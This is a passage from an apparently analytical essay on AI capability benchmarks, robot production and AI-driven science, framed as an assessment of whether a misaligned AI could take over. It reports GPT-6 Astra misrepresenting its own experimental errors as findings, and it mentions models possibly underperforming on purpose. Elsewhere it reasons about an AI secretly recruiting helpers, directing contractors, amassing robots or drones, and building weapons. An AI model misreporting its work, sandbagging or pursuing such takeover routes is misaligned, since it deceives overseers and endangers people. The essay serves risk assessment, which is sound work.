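Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the AI's time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is 50%), and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is ten hours and b is 1, the AI has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person two and a half hours, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about six minutes. An AI with a long time horizon can therefore still be unreliable on much shorter tasks.

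In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. If time horizons have since doubled every four months, the pace Kokotajlo estimated in April, they would be around 80 hours by December, or two working weeks. This extrapolation starts from a very uncertain estimate.

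The figure also applies mainly to software. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when the AI has to look at a screen and click on things. That would reduce 14.5 hours to between 9 and 22 minutes. AI has improved at this since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took almost twice as long.

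For remote work in general, longer tasks may not be harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons for the RLI, but they didn't fit because models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they can't playtest a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found something similar with simpler tasks. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 judgements of AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks from American jobs. AI's success rate fell only gradually as tasks got longer, and AI was improving at many tasks together rather than suddenly mastering a few. If the rest of remote work follows this pattern, AI may become a competent remote worker gradually, doing an acceptable job more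 and more often until people stop checking its work, rather than on a particular day.

### Epoch AI tries to replace its own staff

Most tests of AI use tasks designed for testing. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has instead tried giving AI its own employees' work.

Epoch AI describes how one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried using AI tools for three tasks in February 2026. Claude Code rebuilt the website for an economic model, but many of the predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after about forty comments it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text of a finished article to the newsletter site Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the post to more than ten thousand subscribers.

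Epoch then ran a larger and more systematic version of the exercise. In October it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

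In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's staff graded work by AI models against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since it may have met the easier requirements. A manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

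GPT-6 Astra once ran a small experiment on other AI models and mistakenly allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, which would have misled anyone who read only the conclusions.

In November, Hong (2026) reported the results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of AI benchmarks. None of the six models reached the standard for an employee on any task. Two Claude models came closest, analysing a data centre as well as a contractor would.

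The models' main weaknesses were in research. They reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so asking them to check their own work might not have helped much.

A model can average 82% and still fail every task, because a task has many requirements that must all be met. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each. It would meet all of them about 2% of the time. To meet them all half the time, it would need an almost 97% chance of meeting each one. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how a model could improve for a long time without completing any tasks and then start completing many.

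The zero may understate how close AI is to a competent remote worker. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove the tasks that AI masters, the remaining ones will always make AI look incapable. Epoch also employs specialists and has high standards, which many people who earn a living from remote work don't meet. The 17-point gain from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 looks like rapid progress if the two rounds were comparable, although GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than its predecessor.

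### Why AI does better when it can check its work

Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published by Redwood Research, offers an explanation for AI's uneven progress. Some software tasks have results that a computer can check quickly and cheaply. An AI can write tests for such a task, run its program against them, fix whatever fails and repeat this for days. It will make bad decisions, but the tests will expose many of them.

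Easy checking also helps during training. Developers can automatically reward a model each time it passes a test, but rewarding it for a wise decision is much harder. This helps explain AI's recent results in mathematics and cryptography, where checking an answer is often far easier than finding one.

Greenblatt estimated that on 1 March 2026, the best public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on easily checked tasks that didn't need many new ideas. This means they could complete about half of the tasks that would take a human that long. He thought the length at which they would succeed 90% of the time was much shorter. The 50% time horizon was around 20 times METR's, although he had expected it to be only four times as long. For ordinary tasks inside AI companies, he put the time horizon at a half or a third of METR's, so the same model might handle tasks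 40 to 60 times longer if it could easily check the results.

Greenblatt's own experiments had similar results. He gave AI agents two software projects that would take a person between 3 and 30 years, and they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. When he asked them to improve something in AI research that experts had already greatly improved, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They had few good ideas, chose badly between them and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Greenblatt thinks this kind of judgement is improving substantially more slowly than AI's general ability to carry out tasks. He also thinks 15 minutes of advice a day from a person could help a lot, because many of the mistakes are obvious to someone who remembers the project's purpose.

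OpenAI designed its GDPval test to be closer to ordinary work, with realistic tasks from 44 occupations that hundreds of experts helped to write. Soon after it came out, GPT-5.2 matched the experts, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. Yet Epoch AI points out that AI's effects on the economy remained small. Its explanation is that tests have to be run quickly and often, so their designers choose tidy tasks with clear limits. A GDPval task comes with instructions and the necessary files, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is, who has the files and whether the task is worth doing.

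Mercor has made an extended version of GDPval, and every leading model scores lower on it:

| Model | Original GDPval | Mercor's version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Of the five models, Fable 5 scores lowest on the original tasks and highest on the new ones, possibly because developers had trained the other models on tasks very similar to the original ones. The new tasks may also be harder in ways that suit Fable 5.

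In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the RLI and Mercor's test of professional tasks. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for even a perfect score to show that AI could take over a whole profession.

### What it takes to direct people

An AI could hire people to do whatever it does badly. If it can't draw a usable floor plan, it can pay an architect, and the average RLI project cost only about $600. A low RLI score is therefore not much of an obstacle to an AI with money, provided it can recognise good work.

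The Center for AI Safety tested something close to this skill when it built an AI judge to replace its human judges. The AI judge opened each piece of work in the right application and decided whether a client would accept it. After some adjustment, it accepted about as much of the older models' work as people did. But it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of the work it approved was not good enough. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so an AI might be able to tell which contractors are better overall but still pay for a lot of bad work.

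Poor judgement would matter less for physical jobs with obvious results. If a generator doesn't run, an AI could ask the technician to try again. Greenblatt's agents could also make mistakes safely, because a failed test does almost no harm and nobody else hears about it. But an AI trying to persuade an official to help with something illegal might get only one attempt, since a person who refuses can warn others. A 50% success rate that is impressive in software would therefore be dangerous for an AI recruiting helpers in secret.

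Longer projects give an AI more chances to make mistakes. The ORGWorld benchmark tested 18 models on simulated nine-hour workdays, with changing responsibilities and rules to follow. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, and 13 of the models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). If Fable 5.2's chance of success were the same every day and independent of earlier days, it would complete all five days of a working week about 16% of the time. Most employees also have bad days without ruining their companies, so much depends on how serious the failures are and whether the AI can recover from them.

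Learning on the job seems to be a clearer weakness. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* describes a July 2026 test in which Epoch had leading models play the board game Earthborne Rangers 30 times. The models didn't improve, and they scored far below expert players. An AI with this weakness would struggle to pick up the tacit knowledge that Lee described, so it would depend longer on the experienced workers who have it.

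Managing people is the ability that matters most here, but these tests reveal the least about it. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but deliberately leaves dealing with other people out of that definition. The RLI's agents have no colleagues, and Epoch's had no one to ask for help. None of these tests measures whether an AI could keep a thousand workers motivated for a year, settle their quarrels or notice that one of them was about to go to the police.

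The scores could also be too low. Testers may not have found the best way to use a model, and a misaligned model might do badly on purpose. Testers also usually grade one agent, or a small team, on one task, while Karnofsky imagined hundreds of millions of copies. More copies could divide up a project and check each other's work, much as the second agent did in the RLI. Extra copies would help less with judgement, because copies that share a blind spot will tend to approve the same mistakes.

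## How close general-purpose robots are

An AI with enough general-purpose robots would no longer need to manage people. Getting them depends on both what robots can do and how many of them factories can make. The robots would need to be able to do jobs such as repairing a substation, and fifty of them would be too few to help much.

### What robots can already do

Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) graded how well robots could do 14 tasks without human control. That condition excludes most factory robots, which repeat programmed movements or have a person steering them. For each task, the grade is for the robot that did it best, whether or not it was humanoid.

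| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have some of the skills, with severe limitations | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
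| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, but only in a few places or roles | Delivering food, carrying a person through a building |
| Production deployment | Companies use robots for the task commercially, and it pays | Picking items in a warehouse, inspecting things underwater |

Warehouse picking is the manual task that robots do best. Amazon's Vulcan, a robotic arm, moves items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls a person when it can't handle something. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such robots succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%. But Vulcan can barely move from its spot and works in an area that people don't enter.

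Sorting packages is harder. In an hour of unedited video, a humanoid made by the California company Figure sorted them with about 95% accuracy, at a quarter of an average worker's speed. Its errors are a bigger problem than its slowness. A robot that slow could still do as much in a week as a person does in 35 hours if it worked 20 hours every day. But at 300 packages an hour, a person would have to correct about 15 mistakes every hour.

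No one has tried to make a robot connect all the cables inside a PC, where there is little room and it is hard to see. In the open, one robot plugged in four types of rigid connector without a failure, but took 27 seconds per connector. Flexible cables are more difficult because they twist and sag. The Chinese battery maker CATL says that its humanoids plug them into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. Robots have barely begun to assemble furniture. In the best demonstration, a robot at Berkeley positioned planks for a simple shelf while a person put in all the screws.

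How well robots fold laundry depends heavily on the details of the task. Robots from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99% meeting the required quality. Clothes vary more than towels. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans, which took its robot at least ten times as long as they take a person.

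The 14 tasks don't include repairing a power line or a chip-making machine. These repairs are more like wiring a PC or assembling furniture than warehouse picking, because they involve tools, cramped spaces and many steps. Robots are much better at moving around, where small errors matter less. A robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass. Thousands of driverless trucks carry ore in remote mines, and drones inspect the insides of boilers. An AI could therefore use robots to find many faults today, but would usually need a person to fix them.

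### New objects and new places

Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is *transfer*, a robot's ability to use a skill on objects or in places that weren't in its training. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) also calls this a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity. Most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one setting. For example, Physical Intelligence's robot has unlocked a door with a key, but the company hasn't shown it opening a door with a different lock.

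A warehouse owner can use robots that can't transfer skills to new settings by arranging the building around them. That doesn't work on a construction site or at a damaged substation, where the job keeps changing. Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of training data for most of its hardest demonstrations. That effort is easy to justify for a movement that a robot will repeat a million times, but much harder to justify for a repair that comes up once a year.

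Developers hope to improve transfer with *robot foundation models*, which learn from a broad range of data before they train for a particular task. The Toyota Research Institute compared one with models trained for single tasks, in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The foundation model did at least as well on nearly all the tasks. Physical Intelligence's models have tidied bedrooms and folded unfamiliar clothes in homes that were new to them, though often not at the first attempt.

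Figure published a stronger result in September 2026. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that its humanoids tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, completing 56% of the trials. A model that had not first learned from Figure's large dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. The scoring was strict, in that a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task and failed if a person had to step in for safety, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*.

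The robots had already learned these three chores elsewhere, so the trials tested new places and objects but not new tasks. A 56% success rate is low for everyday use, since a robot that attempted five chores in a row would complete all of them only about 6% of the time. Perhaps more importantly, each time Figure doubled the human data, the model got better, by a predictable amount, at predicting the robot's next movement. If that continues, companies could improve transfer by collecting more data. But better predictions don't guarantee a proportionate rise in completed chores, and Figure, which ran the tests itself, measured the trend only over an eightfold increase in data.

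Humanoids do better in factories, where they can practise one job. Xiaomi's humanoids reached a 98% success rate on some tasks in a car factory after four months of adjustments, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). Salvador reports that a Figure robot at a BMW plant in South Carolina moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. At that pace, a robot with a 98% success rate would fail about once every 40 minutes.

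Better general-purpose AI could help with transfer, because it already has a lot of information about objects that are unfamiliar to the robot. Anthropic tested general AI models as supervisors of a robot *policy*, a program that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The strongest models helped with tasks that the policy couldn't do alone, but the policy did slightly better without supervision on its other tasks. The general models were far worse when they controlled the arm directly. An AI as capable as a competent remote worker might therefore make existing robots more useful without immediately making them general-purpose.

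1X advertises its $20,000 NEO home robot as having basic autonomy, and owners can book a human expert to supervise more complicated chores remotely. An AI that could do the expert's job would make such robots more useful without any change to their bodies.

### Whether robots need a sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades and whose companies' products include the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies are training humanoids on the wrong data. He accepts that AI learned to recognise speech, label images and write by studying huge numbers of examples. But in each case engineers already had good ways to record the information that mattered, and they have no equivalent for touch. For speech, telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs to hear.

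A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip, and video records nothing they sense. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Brooks also points out that nobody has made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. In September 2025 he wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said six months earlier that useful humanoids were only a few years away.

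One reader of Brooks's essay objected that the match experiment was a poor comparison because the woman had learned the task with a sense of touch and then lost it, whereas a robot could learn to work without touch from the start. Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that factory workers need a different kind of dexterity and often have to find things by feel in places they can't see.

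Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, devised a better test. In September 2025 he set 15 household challenges for humanoids and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within about three months, robots from Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them, including using a key and spreading peanut butter. The robots had simple grippers and cameras but no force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson explains that a robot can judge how hard it is pressing by using a camera near the gripper to see how much its rubber fingers, the knife and the bread bend. Holson had thought that home robots were at least 15 years away, but he now says they are at least six years away.

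The result is good evidence that control software can make up for poor hardware on more tasks than experts expected, but weaker evidence that it can do so reliably. Rivière and Denain report that the robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average, and took about five times as long as a person would to use the key. A camera is also little use when something blocks its view, as when a mechanic feels for a loose bolt behind a panel. Figure's trials in 30 homes provide less evidence about touch, because handling toys, towels and bedding doesn't need much precision.

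Robot makers may add the missing senses anyway. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a newer robot with cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its fingertips. The touch sensors are still far cruder than human skin, but a robot that can also see what it is holding may not need 17,000 touch receptors.

Brooks expects plenty of useful robots within 15 years, but he thinks they will have wheels, grippers and suction cups, and that people will call them humanoids anyway. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in this view, just as humanoid makers have in theirs. He doubts that a robot will soon be able to do any human job without changes to the workplace. An AI in charge of a factory could make those changes, and robots that Brooks wouldn't call dexterous might be enough for it.

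Brooks also worries about safety. Doubling a robot's height makes it about eight times heavier, so it needs roughly eight times as much energy to keep its balance and can badly injure someone when it falls. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. This danger could delay companies that want robots to work alongside their staff, but it would matter much less to an AI that wanted robots to work without people.

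### How many robots factories can make

The numbers in Epoch AI's production report from April 2026 show how few humanoids there are compared with simpler machines:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

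Epoch warns against relying on the humanoid trend, because doubling output from a few thousand is much easier than doubling it from half a million. Shipments have kept growing quickly. They passed 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by HumanoidMegaHub. A six-month doubling time would mean about 64,000 for the whole year. Manufacturers would have to ship 26,000 in the last quarter to reach that, so growth has probably slowed a little.

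Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Few of these robots do physical work that an AI would need. Counterpoint counted about 22,000 robots, of which more than 60% went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing (杨, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*, 2026). Only about 4,000 therefore went to factories and warehouses.

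Drones are far more numerous than general-purpose robots, and they can be made without specialised factories. During the war in Ukraine, production of small remotely piloted drones began in small workshops and grew to more than 2 million a year. An AI might therefore have enough machines to watch or attack people well before it had enough to do their work.

Epoch estimates that, with unlimited money and demand, a new humanoid robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an old car plant could take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with around 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

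A new Chinese factory suggests that Epoch's estimate of the floor space needed to build robots is about right. UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou covers 14,000 square metres and has a planned capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). That is about 0.7 robots per square metre a year, while Epoch assumes about one. An AI that wanted a robot workforce would therefore need many human workers at first.

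The scarcest parts are *reducers*, precision gears that sit between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but weakly, and a reducer lowers the speed and raises the turning force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Epoch's typical humanoid has six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal ones a year, which limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the output of 2025. The actual limit is lower because other machines need these gears too.

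Suppliers can make more reducers, which require precision of micrometres rather than the nanometres of computer chips. Epoch expects output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, even without a surge in demand. Other parts would then start to run short. The current supply of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure force and position, is enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year.

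Whether robots need dexterous hands also affects how many can be built. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators, the parts that produce movement, in each hand. Many would need strain wave gears, which are compact speed-reducing gears used in wrists and fingers. If such hands tripled the number of these gears in each robot, the present supply would be enough for about 330,000 humanoids a year instead of a million. If simple grippers are good enough, robots will be easier to mass-produce and control.

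### A surge in demand at the end of 2027

Epoch imagines a scenario in which robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand for them almost unlimited. It assumes that humanoid output has reached 200,000 a year by then and is doubling every nine months (about 2.5-fold growth a year).

One way to estimate how fast humanoid production could grow is to look at earlier emergencies. American fighter production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. The same increase would make humanoid production grow about 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold a year. After three years, output would rise from 200,000 to between 9 and 34 million a year, which Epoch gives as roughly 10 to 30 million.

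Epoch's estimates are lower when it accounts for factories and parts, because companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity. It thinks making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible if gear makers expand aggressively. More than 15 million would take unusually good luck, and probably robots with simple hands.

The total number of robots would matter more to an AI than these yearly rates. Suppose output stays at 200,000 during 2028 and then grows at a steady rate for two years until it reaches 1.5 to 3 million a year. Including earlier models, companies would have made about 1.7 to 2.5 million humanoids by the end of 2030. If all of them worked around the clock at human speed and never broke down, they would do the work of about 7 to 11 million full-time employees, or roughly 0.2% of the world's working-age population.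 At the speed of Figure's package sorter, they would do the work of 2 to 3 million.

The clearly achievable output would not provide enough robots by 2030 to replace the tens of millions of people Lee thought today's AI systems need. If output reached 5 to 10 million a year, the same calculation gives 3.4 to 5.4 million robots, equivalent to 15 to 24 million employees. That is close to the bottom of Lee's range, but the robots could replace that many people only if they were as capable as those people and in the right places.

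The scenario leaves out robots that build other robots. These could eventually bring the much shorter doubling times of a fully automated economy, but there would be too few of them in 2028 to make much difference. It also leaves out superhuman AI management of human builders and engineers, which could help sooner. If this brought the new factories into operation six months earlier, and output then grew at the same rate, production at the end of 2030 would be about 2.5 to 6 million a year instead of 1.5 to 3 million.

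The starting date is the scenario's most doubtful assumption. In February 2026 robots were doing only four of Rivière and Denain's 14 tasks outside the lab, and three of those consisted mainly of moving around. Progress since then has been quick, but Holson's revised estimate for home robots is still the 2030s. If robots became capable enough only in 2030, a workforce of millions would also be delayed, though probably by less than three years, because manufacturers would have kept expanding in the meantime.

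## Superhuman science and the step from discovery to weapon

To avoid waiting for millions of robots, an AI might try to invent a weapon that requires less physical labor. It would first need superhuman scientific ability, which most writers expected to arrive after AI could do ordinary work. In *AI 2027*, that ability comes five months after AI can serve as a cheap remote worker. Karnofsky also starts his argument with human-level AI and leaves more advanced weapons for later.

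In 2026, AI solved problems in mathematics and cryptography that had defeated the best specialists, even though it still couldn't do a whole office job.

### Three results from 2026

HAWK was a method for signing digital messages so that even a quantum computer couldn't forge the signature. Nobody had deployed it yet, but it was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

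Willison (2026) quotes a prompt from Anthropic's cryptography work that year, in which the researcher told the model "we are not looking for low hanging fruit" and asked for hard findings. That is encouragement rather than a mathematical idea, although the researcher may have contributed more than this one prompt shows.

The second result concerns matrix multiplication, one of the most common operations in computing. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω arithmetic operations, where ω is called the *exponent*. The method taught in schools has an exponent of 3, so doubling n makes the work eight times as large. Decades of research had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible value to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI arrived at 9/4 instead. In October, OpenAI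 released a proof that 9/4 is achievable, which outside researchers have since reproduced. In November, it released its own proof that nothing lower is possible and reported that it had formalised the value of the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. With an exponent of 9/4, doubling n makes the work about 4.8 times as large.

An unreleased model produced the October proof, along with hundreds of others that OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most of them took one prompt to one AI agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. People then built on the October proof, which had shown that faster methods exist but had not given one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) showed how to construct them. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying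 matrices via polynomials*, extended the result from the complex numbers to every *field*, meaning every number system that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

The most famous of the three results is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that within a day dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof.

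Alpöge contributed much more than a prompt. By his account, which appears in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that Quanta Magazine contrasted his months of expert guidance with OpenAI's single prompts. In August, Anthropic had described an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but found a new result about the Riemann zeta function. Claude may have needed Alpöge's direction, or it may have improved by November.

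Forecasters had expected the proof to come much later. A week before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted it for around 2035, and in July it had predicted the 2040s. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). This is a reason to be less confident that AI is decades away from a comparable result in chemistry or engineering.

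That month AI was still falling short on Epoch AI's office tasks, though, and Williams suggests it may be able to solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. To get a brilliant weapon design built, an AI would have to choose suppliers, settle problems with contractors and notice bad work, much as a wedding planner does. So even if superhuman science arrives first, an AI would still need most of the skills of a competent remote worker before it could get the weapon built.

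### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Mathematics suits AI partly because failed attempts cost little. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model produced its 372 October results from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9%. They estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each of the 3,600 or so failures cost about the same, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, and the failures left nothing to clean up.

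A computer can also catch the mistakes. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and Maier points out that none of the three had been checked in Lean.

Protein design has a similar success rate, but checking the designs is much more expensive. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, with specialised biology models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. Each protein was meant to bind, or stick, to a particular target molecule. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

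This is an impressive result for models that weren't built for biology. But someone still had to make and test the proteins, including the 89% that failed. If the models could have picked out the successful designs beforehand, there would have been little reason to test the rest.

Suppose an inventor needs ten new proteins to work together, and each design has an independent 11% chance of working. If the inventor makes one design for each protein, the chance that all ten work is about one in four billion. A laboratory that can test each protein separately would need only about 91 designs on average, but an AI can't do that testing on its own chips. Real devices would be harder, because parts that bind to the right molecule can still fail to work together. The need for testing is a problem for the older nanotechnology story, in which an AI designs proteins and has someone mix them.

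Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". That may be right, but it leaves out how much physical work a test can take. Whether a new engine runs is as definite as whether a proof checks in Lean, but somebody has to build the engine to find out. An AI can try a million proofs overnight without anyone noticing, whereas building a million engines would need a large industry.

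An AI with more accurate simulations than today's could skip many experiments. Aircraft designers already test wings on computers before they build any, though they still fly prototypes. A simulation is only as good as the measurements behind it, and there may be few measurements for a truly new weapon.

When AI speeds up only some steps of a project, the other steps soon take up most of the time. *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026) estimates that AI makes its author about 50% more productive at mathematics, even though AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours. If AI makes a share f of a job almost instant and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes about 1/(1 − f) times as fast, so we would expect a speed-up of 1.5 if AI did one third of the work. If thinking takes up a third of a nine-year weapons project, instant thinking would still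 leave six years of experiments and construction. A very capable AI would shorten those too by choosing better experiments and running more of them at once, but running more at once takes more laboratories and staff.

Mathematicians had also done some of the work in advance by stating the problems precisely. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined 38 groups of the October papers and found that they often applied established methods in new settings. One used a 2009 theorem about computer circuits to solve a problem in number theory. Knowing methods from many fields would help an engineer too. But nobody has specified, precisely enough for a computer to check, what a decisive new weapon would have to do against defenders who adapt.

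### From an idea to a usable weapon

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that every step on a path to catastrophe needs its own evidence, so an exceptional performance on a cognitive task isn't evidence for the whole path. A new weapon has to go through at least four stages:

| Stage | What an AI could do from a data centre | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Develop theory, run simulations, propose designs | Nothing more if theory is enough, otherwise a laboratory |
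| Testing | Plan experiments and interpret the results | Materials, equipment, and technicians or laboratory robots |
| Manufacture | Plan production and order supplies | An existing factory and its staff, or people or robots to build a new one |
| Delivery | Plan the operation and steer any vehicles it controls | People or machines to move, maintain and use the weapon |

The 2026 results in mathematics and cryptography belong to the first row. The protein designs reach the second, with help.

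Much of the work of making a weapon can come after the scientific discovery, as it did with the atomic bomb. Scientists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. The Manhattan Project employed around 130,000 people at its peak. It spent roughly four-fifths of its money on plants that produced the nuclear material and only a small share on the laboratory that designed the bomb. Even with a better theorist at the start, the project would still have had to build the plants. Other weapons need far less industry, so the atomic bomb is closer to an upper limit than a typical case.

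An AI might use existing facilities instead of building new ones. Many companies run experiments or make parts for customers they never meet, and their staff would supply the labour without the AI recruiting them. Laboratory robots could take over some of the testing well before general-purpose robots exist, because they stay at one bench and repeat a few movements. Technicians still load and repair them and unpack the deliveries. The more unusual the weapon, the less likely ordinary suppliers are to be able to make it, and the more likely they are to ask what it is for.

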